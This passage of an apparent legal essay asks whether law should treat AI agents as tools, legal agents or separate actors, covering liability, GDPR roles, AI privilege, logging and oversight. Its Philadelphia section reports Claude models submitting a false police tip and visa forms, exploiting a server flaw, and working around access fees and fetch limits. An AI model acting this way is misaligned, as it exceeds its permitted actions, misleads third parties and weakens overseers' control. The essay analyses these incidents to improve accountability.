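If the AI agent were a separate actor, it would have made the hotel contract itself, and Ana would just be the person whose card it used. Federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability to $50 when someone uses her credit card without authority. Ana could argue that the AI agent had no authority to spend $900.

An Alabama appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Martin v. American Express* (1978), where the card user was a person. Robert Martin had given his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him not to charge more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held Martin liable because he had voluntarily let the man use the card. If a court followed that decision, Ana would have to pay the $900, and her claim for the extra $500 would be against the AI agent. If the card company reversed the charge instead, the hotel would have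 to sue the AI agent for any loss on the room. Ben's claim for his medical bills would also be against the AI agent.

None of them would collect anything without insurance or a fund. The provider would owe nothing under the strong form of the label.

The label might also let Ana say that somebody else had sent the medical letter to the hotel. But the police could then compare the AI agent to Hoffa's confidant, Partin, and argue that she had exposed her whole inbox to an outsider who was free to talk. That argument would misdescribe what she did, because letting a program search for travel dates is different from confiding in a person.

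## Duties placed on the provider

A legislature could protect Ana's medical letter by placing duties on the company that runs the AI agent, because that company holds her data. It would not have to decide what the software is, just as it can regulate banks without deciding whether a cash machine counts as a clerk. The European Union already largely takes this approach, and Americans have proposed similar rules.

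### Controllers and processors

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller determines the purposes and means of using personal data, or roughly why and how it is used. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and must follow the controller's instructions. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. So a company could be a processor when it sorts a customer's emails and a controller when it trains a model on them.

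AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, treats AI agents as "means" that a controller chooses, which leaves the controller responsible. Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the ICO, takes the same view. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, which sets out early thinking rather than formal guidance, says that AI agents have no legal status of their own, so a company cannot escape responsibility by blaming one for a mistake.

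The AEPD classifies the outside companies that an AI agent contacts by first asking what their roles would be if no AI were involved. Suppose Ana's employer used an AI agent to arrange a business trip for her. A website that supplied train times without learning who wanted them would have no role. A company whose language model read Ana's documents to plan the trip would be the employer's processor, and so would a provider that supplied the whole AI agent as a service. The hotel would be a controller, because it uses guests' details for its own business. If the AI agent ran entirely on the employer's machines, there would be no other company to classify.

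Ana's private booking is harder to classify. The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, and the AEPD leaves such use out of its guidance. Ana is therefore not a controller, and the provider cannot easily claim it was only following a controller's instructions. But the GDPR does apply to companies that supply the means for household activities. The provider of a consumer service is probably a controller, since it decides how long to keep the records and whether to reuse them. OpenAI accepts that role for European consumers who use ChatGPT, but acts as a processor for its business customers.

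### When the software picks the recipient

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, lets processors make technical choices, such as which software to use. It reserves essential decisions for controllers, including which data to use and who may receive it. Ana's AI agent made one of these essential decisions when it sent her letter to the hotel. Nobody at the provider had picked the hotel, so the provider might argue that it had determined nothing.

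The EU's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Google Spain* (2014). Google said its search engine indexed web pages without distinguishing personal data from other data, and that it had no control over the data. The court held that Google was still a controller because it had determined the purposes and means of the indexing. An AI agent has more freedom than an indexing program, but its provider still decides what the agent can open and whether it needs approval before sending anything.

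British regulators reason in much the same way. The ICO accepts that companies do not fully control what AI agents do, but says they still decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate. Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, adds that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an AI system do the work.

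Responsibility is less clear when several companies contribute to one AI agent. The UK regulator asked companies for evidence on who counts as the controller, which it will use in a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). *Fashion ID* (2019) offers one possible answer. A German clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the EU court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Dividing responsibility by step would suit AI agents well, as long as someone records the steps.

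In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive does not cover the disclosure of Ana's letter, but the GDPR does, because it allows her to claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU court held in 2023 that a company whose data has leaked must prove that its security measures were appropriate. Ana would still have to show that the disclosure harmed her, but she would not need the provider's logs to show that the provider had been careless.

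Regulators can also act before anyone is harmed. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages they reached through AI agents. The commission said such training breaks the GDPR. It was also concerned about the people at the other end of the messages, who probably don't know that an AI agent is reading them. Ana's doctor is one of these people. A duty on the provider can protect both Ana and her doctor, whereas calling Ana's software a tool or a legal agent would not help the doctor. But the statement covers only training, and the GDPR lets a company hand over data when the law requires it to.

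### Loyalty from a company

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. In a 2016 article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed borrowing from the law on doctors and lawyers. As fiduciaries, they must by law put their clients' interests first, because clients have to trust them with sensitive facts and can't easily check what they do. Balkin thought people depend on online companies in a similar way, so he wanted the law to treat those companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A company could still earn money from users' data, but could not use it to betray or manipulate them.

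The proposal avoids the objection that software cannot owe loyalty, because the provider would owe it, whether or not the provider was the user's legal agent. If Ana's provider took a secret commission to steer her to a more expensive hotel, it would break its duty of loyalty. If the provider let her AI agent attach private documents to messages without any check, it might break its duty of care.

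Kiel Brennan-Marquez had already applied the idea to the police in *Fourth Amendment Fiduciaries* (2015), arguing that the third-party doctrine should not cover information that people entrust to a fiduciary. This rule would help Ana with her letter, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it. In *Couch*, the accountant's duty to his client did not keep her tax records from the government.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a company makes more money by collecting more data and keeping people online for longer, its directors can't put both shareholders and users first. A doctor's income does not normally depend on acting against patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague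 duty would make the largest companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or banning some business models.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, shareholders could not complain when directors obeyed it. He is right about company law. Investment firms, for example, have shareholders of their own and still owe duties to their clients. But Khan and Pozen are right that a company with a strong financial reason to read its duty narrowly will probably do so, and that a judge may struggle to say what loyalty requires of a recommendation.

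An AI agent provider's conflict of interest depends on who pays it. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to mislead Ana than one that sells advertisements or takes commissions from hotels. Chatbots have begun to carry advertising, and the ICO wants people to understand how what they type may affect the advertisements they see. A specific rule against undisclosed commissions would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty.

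### The chats OpenAI had to keep

A court order usually overrides a duty of confidentiality. For example, OpenAI had told its customers that it would normally erase deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get round paywalls would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts, but not large business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise.

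The people whose chats OpenAI was keeping were not parties to the case. One of them asked to join so he could object to the order, which he called mass surveillance, but Wang refused. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats mostly ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to store the ones it had saved since the spring.

The publishers also asked for 120 million conversations, to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. It objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, but Wang, and then Judge Stein in January 2026, ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. Stein found no rule that required the court to choose the least intrusive way of getting the evidence. No higher court appears to have changed the ruling. OpenAI has gone back to its usual deletion schedule for new chats.

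Removing names does not always hide who wrote something. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name. New York Times reporters identified one user, Thelma Arnold of Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. The ChatGPT sample is safer because a court order limits who can see it and how they can use it. But a long conversation can reveal more than a list of searches, and an AI agent's records might include an entire inbox.

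A stricter promise from OpenAI to its users would not have helped, because OpenAI did not choose to break the one it made. Its promise could not bind a judge deciding what evidence the publishers needed.

### Altman's privilege

About three weeks after the preservation order, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege". He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In September 2025 he added that there would be exceptions. Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and human reviewers would see the worst cases. Altman had identified a real problem, since people tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist. OpenAI also stood to benefit, because a privilege would have given it a much better objection to producing the 20 million chats.

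In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins identifies four features that existing privileges share: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a conversation held for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. He thinks conversations with AI have none of them. The Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) only after almost every state had done so and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. Nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots. Robbins also argues that doing similar work to a professional does not entitle software to a privilege, since nobody proposes one for calculators, which can do an accountant's sums.

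Robbins's point about secrecy is a better reason for judges to refuse the privilege than for Congress to do so, because a statute could impose the missing duty on providers. Robbins also recommends confidentiality statutes for sensitive uses such as mental-health support. His point about purpose is harder to answer. Ana's agent records contain a hotel order, a medical letter and perhaps a lawyer's advice about her lease. A privilege covering all of these records would protect a lot of ordinary shopping, and a narrower one would require a judge to sort them.

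An AI privilege would make it harder for people to get evidence. Detectives with a warrant could not normally use privileged conversations, and prosecutors would often need a separate team to separate out the protected material. The attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. If an AI privilege did too, and had no exception for dangerous users, the families in Tumbler Ridge might never have seen the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Publishers would find it harder to prove copying. Ben, who fell ill after the AI agent sent the restaurant the wrong message, might not be able to see the instructions behind it unless Ana agreed. He could still prove what the message said, because a privilege protects confidential communications, not the underlying facts.

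Robbins also fears that a privilege would hide companies' mistakes from regulators. That risk depends on who holds the privilege. The attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so a lawyer cannot use it to stop the client from suing. If the user held the AI privilege, she could waive it and show a regulator everything. But a regulator investigating a fault that affected thousands of people would need thousands of waivers.

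Supporters can point to people who can't afford a lawyer and ask a chatbot about an eviction or a divorce instead. A richer person's questions to a lawyer are privileged, but the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, warns that a chatbot user's opponent in court may demand her questions from her or from the provider. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* describes legal commentators as split over whether attorney-client privilege should ever cover such chats. Robbins answers a similar point about therapy by saying that it shows a shortage of services. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who has to answer an eviction notice this week.

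Ward, a lawyer, suggests a narrower rule, under which using an AI service would not destroy privilege if the service is "essential to and in furtherance" of a conversation that is already privileged. He admits this is probably far less than Altman wanted. The rule would protect a client who uses AI to translate her lawyer's letter, and it would not hide anything that courts can now see. It is a better first step than a general privilege.

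Robbins would also require providers to keep data for only short periods and to get users' agreement before training on sensitive chats. Of his proposals, the limit on retention would do most to protect users from subpoenas, because a provider cannot hand over data it has erased.

### What a provider cannot hand over

A provider can design a service so that it can't read its users' records. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move Location History, the records at issue in *Chatrie*, onto users' phones. It finished the move in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for those records. Users can keep a backup on Google's servers, but Google encrypts the backup so that the company can't read it. Police with a warrant can still search a suspect's phone, but they can no longer ask Google to search everyone's Location History to find out who was near a credit union.

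The change also had drawbacks. Users could no longer see their history on Google's website. In March 2025, while the move was still under way, a fault erased some users' records, which they could recover only if they had made a backup.

The ICO found that the design of an AI agent affects how data protection law applies to it. Some parts would be easier to move out of the provider's reach than others:

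| Part of the AI agent | How to keep it from the provider | What would still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Memories and saved documents | Store them on the user's device, with backups only she can unlock | Whatever the model needs for the current task |
| Passwords and card details | Let a program on the device fill them in | The payment, which the hotel and card company see |
| Mailbox search | Use a small model on the device to find relevant messages | Any messages it passes to a larger model |
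| Action log | Store it on the device | The provider's record of requests to its servers |
| Main model | Run it on the device, or on servers the provider cannot look inside | Every prompt, if it runs on ordinary servers |

The main model is the hardest part to move onto the user's device, because the most capable models are too large for a laptop or phone. Some companies use servers that keep data encrypted in memory and let the user's device check the servers' software before sending anything. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is designed to delete each request after answering it and to prevent Apple's staff from reading it. These protections are much stronger than a privacy policy, but users have to trust the hardware, and researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from some chips designed for this purpose.

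It matters whether the provider is unable to keep a record or has chosen not to. NuVox, Steven Warshak's email provider, normally deleted his emails until the government asked it to start making copies. A provider that can turn logging back on could face the same request. The government might even ask a court to make a company redesign its product. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled whether Apple had to help.

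Keeping data from the provider has disadvantages for users and the public. A provider that can't read conversations can't notice that someone is planning a shooting, and can't easily find out why its software ignored a $400 limit. The AEPD describes logs as a safeguard, because they let people trace mistakes, and as a risk, because they can become surveillance. An action log on Ana's own laptop would be a sensible compromise. She could give it to her lawyer if she sued the provider, and the police would need to search the laptop or get the log from her.

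None of this would have stopped the AI agent from emailing the letter to the hotel. The AEPD describes a "rule of 2", from browser security, that addresses this risk. Under the rule, an AI agent should not, without supervision, combine exposure to untrusted messages, access to sensitive information and the power to act on its own. Ana's AI agent had all three. A program on her laptop that held any message with a medical attachment until she approved it would have kept the letter from reaching the hotel, and it would not have needed to send the provider a copy.

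## Which label best supports accountability and oversight

None of the labels would require Ana's provider to hold a message with a medical attachment until she approved it. A label affects safeguards indirectly, by influencing who loses money when a safeguard is missing and who has to explain what went wrong. It also affects how much of Ana's inbox other people can read while investigating.

### The labels compared

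The table applies US law to the $900 booking, the medical letter and the message that made Ben ill. The last column also covers treating the software as a third party under data law, because an AI agent that was legally responsible for its own actions would look like an outsider Ana had shown her inbox to.

| Question | Tool | Like a human agent | Separate actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the victim get paid? | Often: Ben can sue Ana or the provider, but he has to prove carelessness or a defect. | More often, if the provider counts as the software's employer and so pays even when it was careful. | Only through insurance or a fund, because the software has no money. |
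| Does the party that could prevent the harm have a reason to? | Partly: the provider may have to pay for Ben's illness, but its terms probably leave the extra $500 with Ana. | Yes, if the provider is Ana's legal agent and owes her the $500. | Hardly: the provider saves money by leaving out safeguards and pays nothing when they are missing. |
| Can anyone trace the act? | Usually: Ana and the provider each want a log that clears them, though the hotel has little reason to ask who is booking. | Yes: the hotel has to ask whom the software acts for and what it may spend. | Less easily: a claim stops at the software, so nobody needs to record who was behind it. |
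| Can someone supervise and stop it? | Yes: whoever answers for the software has a reason to keep control of it. | Yes: a right of control is part of the definition. | Less: a company that supervised the software would weaken its own defence. |
| Does Ana's data stay protected? | Mostly: using her own tool is not disclosure, although the provider may hold a copy. | Partly: a legal agent cannot waive her rights without authority, but a court can usually make one testify. | Least: police could argue that she had confided her whole inbox to an outsider. |

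The separate-actor label does worst in every row. The choice between the other two is closer and depends on who the legal agent is. If the software is the agent, Ana has a $500 claim against something that owns nothing. If the provider is the agent, her claim is worth making, but the software is then the provider's tool. A court could therefore reach the best answers in the middle column and still call the software a tool.

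Prevention probably deserves the most weight, since compensation cannot undo the sending of a medical letter. The tool label is weak here because it gives the provider little financial reason to check the price. Treating the provider somewhat like a travel agency would help, as would a statute that stopped providers from using their terms to avoid paying for purchases over a user's stated limit.

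### Identifiers and spending limits

A hotel currently has few ways to find out who is behind a booking, since some AI agents appear to a website as ordinary browsers. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model of aircraft. Someone dealing with the software could use the identifier to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposes shared systems for linking an AI agent's actions to a user or company, reporting incidents and undoing harmful actions.

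An identifier could also carry Ana's $400 limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, does something similar. The user digitally signs a record of what the software may buy and on what terms, and the shop can check the record before taking payment. A hotel website that ran this check would have refused the $900 booking.

The hotel's reasons for checking Ana's limit depend on the label. If the software is her tool, the hotel may be better off not knowing the limit, because the law of mistake is more likely to release her if the hotel had reason to know of the error. Under agency law, a hotel that ignored a visible limit could not reasonably believe that the AI agent had authority to exceed it. Agency law is better on this point, but courts could get the same result with the tool label by holding that a business has reason to know whatever a quick check of the identifier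 would have shown.

Identifiers also have drawbacks. An identifier that stayed the same across sites would let shops build a profile of Ana, much as tracking cookies do. A new identifier for each task would avoid most of this, as long as only her provider could link it to her name. But either kind would make it easier for a site such as Amazon to block every AI agent except its own, and criminals would leave identifiers off their agents.

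### Approval screens and stop buttons

The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically, and that the people overseeing them be able to override the output or stop the system. Providers and the businesses using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

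Hotel booking is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties would probably not cover Ana's AI agent even after 2027. They would cover software like Workday's if European employers used it to screen applicants. The Act places these duties on companies and gives the software no legal status, which fits the tool label.

Approval screens can protect the provider more than the user. If the law treats the software as a tool and Ana clicks "approve", the provider can say that she chose the room. Someone who sees 30 such screens a day will stop reading them, but a provider worried about lawsuits still has a reason to show them all. The EU Act tries to address this by requiring that human overseers know that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily.

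Under agency law, a principal ratifies an unauthorised act only if she knows the important facts. By that test, the screen would have to state that the room costs $900, that Ana cannot get a refund and that the message includes a letter from her doctor. A button marked "continue" would not be enough. Drawing on computer science, Desai and Riedl similarly propose that AI agents give explanations before acting as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent mistakes. A court could use the ratification test to decide whether an approval counts, without treating the software as a legal agent.

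If the law treated an AI agent as a separate actor, its provider would have a reason to avoid approval screens. A business that tells a contractor exactly how to work starts to look like his employer, and a provider that monitored its agent closely would similarly start to look responsible for it. This would be the label's most harmful effect, because it would reward the companies that supervised their agents least.

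Supervision may fail even if a company wants it to work. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt doubts that monitoring methods designed for people can handle software that acts quickly, at large scale, and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He wants new technical and legal systems to make AI agents more visible. Desai and Riedl reply that software can be monitored better than people can. Both claims are plausible, since a computer can record everything an AI agent does but nobody has time to read the whole record.

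### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips, and the model submitted a form there saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that they did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

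Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company investigated itself and did not publish the number or frequency of the incidents.

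Anthropic had also just told the State Department that a test model had submitted visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department had processed none of them, but Anthropic reported the first application about five months after it was submitted.

Anthropic found most of the October cases by reviewing stored transcripts, so a lack of records does not explain these delays. An earlier review shows how difficult such searches can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three but missed a fourth, from January, which the company discovered in August while gathering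 transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The fourth case is good evidence for outside oversight, because preparing records for somebody else exposed a gap in the company's own search. It also shows that requiring logs is not enough unless someone has to read them by a certain date.

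### Which label would have been faster

Anthropic set the task, ran the software and trained the model, so it was the user, provider and developer. If the law treats Claude as Anthropic's tool, the false tip was the company's own act. The tool label gives Anthropic a reason to prevent such tips, but it sets no deadline for finding or reporting them. The police also had no obvious loss to sue over, since the tip went to spam.

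Agency law could have done more, because it treats a principal as knowing what a legal agent learned on the job. Suppose a statute gave companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If an employee had sent the tip, Anthropic might have counted as knowing about the incident on 18 July, with the report due on 2 August. Under an ordinary reading of the tool label, the 15 days would start only when a person at the company found the transcript, so a slow search would postpone the deadline.

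This is the strongest practical argument for treating an AI agent like a human agent. But it works only if a reporting duty exists, and it would be harsh to assume that a company knows the contents of 481 million transcripts. The statute could instead start the reporting period when a reasonable check of the logs would have revealed the incident. That rule would keep most of the pressure on companies to check promptly, and the law could still call the software a tool.

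The separate-actor label would probably have made the delay longer, because any duty to report would have belonged to Claude and Anthropic would have had less reason to search for the tip.

An identifier would have helped only if somebody had read the tip or the website had been set up to refuse submissions from AI agents. Stopping the model before it submitted the tip would have been better than any report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Some of the October cases arose in tests that deliberately allowed internet access, so a company also needs to check what its software does with that access. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case it described. The company has turned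 off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tooling works reliably.

### Reports that may be used against the company

The White House responded to the October disclosures by telling AI companies to report incidents and fix them. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called this mandatory, but Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalties. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the leaders, is to build the reporting system.

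A company that reports an incident gives evidence against itself, particularly if the law treats the software's act as the company's own. If the law instead treated the software as a third party, so that the company could not be liable, the company would have less to hide but also less reason to find out what had happened.

A better way to encourage reports is to reduce the penalties for companies that make them. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, says the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. American aviation has long had a similar policy, under which a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Any such protection for AI companies should cover only the regulator's penalties. If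 it also blocked private claims, Ben would go uncompensated so that the provider had a reason to report.

### When the log is the user's inbox

The transcripts that Anthropic searched came largely from its own tests and training, so it could keep them without storing much about its customers. A similar archive of Ana's tasks would contain her medical letter, her lawyer's emails and whatever else the AI agent had opened. The provider would need some of this to explain the $900 booking, and the police could ask for all of it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues assess identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and warn that such measures could harm privacy and concentrate power.

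Deleting logs quickly protects users from later demands for them, but it can destroy the evidence of an accident. If Anthropic had erased its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the Philadelphia tip in October. Even the EU's six-month minimum would have been too short for the January break-in, which the company discovered in August. A long retention period therefore makes sense for a company's own tests, which contain no customer's secrets, but is harder to justify for the logs of an agent booking a customer's holiday.

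Providers could instead keep different parts of a user's log for different periods. A short record of the booking might show that the limit was $400, the price was $900, nobody approved the payment and the message to the hotel had one attachment. The provider could keep that record for as long as Ana might sue, and delete the screenshots and the text of her emails within weeks. A hash of the attachment would let her prove later which letter the software had sent, without the provider keeping a copy.

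This would settle most arguments about money. Ben's case would be harder, because he needs to know what was in the email about his allergy and how the software interpreted it. The user, and any injured outsider who notifies the provider in time, should therefore be able to freeze the full log when something goes wrong. Even short records can reveal a lot, such as an entry showing three messages to a cancer clinic without their contents.

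Sealed logs would keep the full record but limit who could open it. The software could encrypt each entry with a key that Ana holds, or with one split between her and an independent custodian. To reveal tampering, each entry could include a hash of the entry before it, so that changing one line would make every later hash wrong. But a provider that cannot read its logs cannot search them for false police tips. It would have to check each action as it happened, and any fault it missed might stay hidden until somebody complained.

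Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict over cockpit voice recorders, which help explain crashes but also pick up pilots' private conversations. Federal law generally stops accident investigators from publishing the recordings. A litigant can get one only if a judge reviews it privately and decides that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. Short retention has been a problem in aviation too. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, investigators could not hear what the crew had said because the recorder kept only two hours of audio and had recorded over it. Congress later required recorders that keep 25 hours.

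The rule about a judge's private review would suit AI agents well. Under that rule, the publishers suing OpenAI would have had to show that a narrower sample would be insufficient before they received 20 million chats.

Congress could also require a warrant whenever the government wants the contents of agent records. This would remove the doubt about whether Ana's booking request is more like an email or a cheque, and a provider could keep useful logs without making its customers easier to investigate. It would not affect Ben, a private party who would ask for the log in a civil suit.

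A warrant rule is harder to justify for regulators. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission objected to a similar proposal for email because, as a civil agency, it cannot get criminal warrants. A strict rule could likewise keep the Federal Trade Commission from examining the logs of a provider whose software had overcharged thousands of people. Regulators should be able to get records of what the software did, with users' names and messages removed, but should need a judge's approval for anything more. These rules could apply whatever the law calls the software, but the tool label makes a warrant rule easier to defend because it treats Ana's use of the software as private activity.

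### One label or several

If every court used the same label, then Ana, the hotel and an insurer could work out in advance who would pay for a mistake. Engineers could design products for one set of rules. Companies would also find it harder to call the software a tool when that helped them and a separate actor when it didn't.

However, the law often treats the same thing differently for different purposes. A company is a legal person, but in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) the Supreme Court held unanimously that AT&T had no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. AT&T had argued that the Act defined "person" to include companies, but the Court replied that "personal" ordinarily refers to individuals. Similarly, the law could treat an AI agent as a tool when it enters a website and hold it to a human assistant's standard of care when it books a room.

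A single label would not always protect Ana consistently either. As with her lawyer's emails, calling the software her tool would protect her medical letter against the provider but hurt her in a dispute over the hotel's copy.

Suppose a provider persuades one court that its AI agent is only a tool, so its users, not the company, accessed a website. If Ben then sues and the provider argues that the software acted on its own, he could rely on judicial estoppel, a rule that can stop a party from winning with one position and then taking the opposite one. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court used it to hold New Hampshire to a river boundary that the state had accepted in an earlier case. Courts ask whether the two positions clearly conflict, whether the earlier court accepted the first, and whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage.

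Estoppel would probably catch the most blatant reversals, but it depends on a court having accepted the earlier position, which doesn't happen if the case settled. The Ninth Circuit applies it to both legal and factual positions, while the Fourth Circuit has limited it to factual ones, and whether software is a tool is at least partly a legal question. A provider could also argue that "tool" had a narrow meaning in the earlier case, as Perplexity could about the Ninth Circuit's ruling. California's AB 316 is more reliable because it bars the argument that the AI caused the harm autonomously, whatever the company said elsewhere. Other states would need a similar law.

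A provider is more likely to evade responsibility by keeping one label than by switching between labels. It can tell Amazon that the user entered the site, tell the hotel that the user booked the room, tell Ana that she accepted the terms, and tell the police that the logs are its own business records. All of this is consistent with describing the software as the user's tool, and it leaves the provider responsible for almost nothing. Requiring one label everywhere would not prevent this, because the dispute is over whose tool the software is.

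The better approach is for every court to call the software a tool and then ask which person or company was responsible for each step. Ana chose to connect her inbox. The provider decided that the AI agent could attach documents and pay without checking her limit. The developer trained the model that may have misread her request. In *Fashion ID*, the EU court divided responsibility between the clothes shop and Facebook in much the same way. This approach is less predictable than a rule that the user always pays, but it gives each party a reason to fix the part it controls.

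The tool label may become harder to apply as people supervise AI agents less. Kolt mentions that it is difficult to hold the founder of a start-up liable for what autonomous software does after his initial instructions. But even if nobody controlled the harmful step, somebody decided to let the software run without supervision, and somebody else sold a product that could run that way. A court can ask whether those decisions were reasonable. Where careful people could still cause serious harm, a legislature could make the provider pay without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance.
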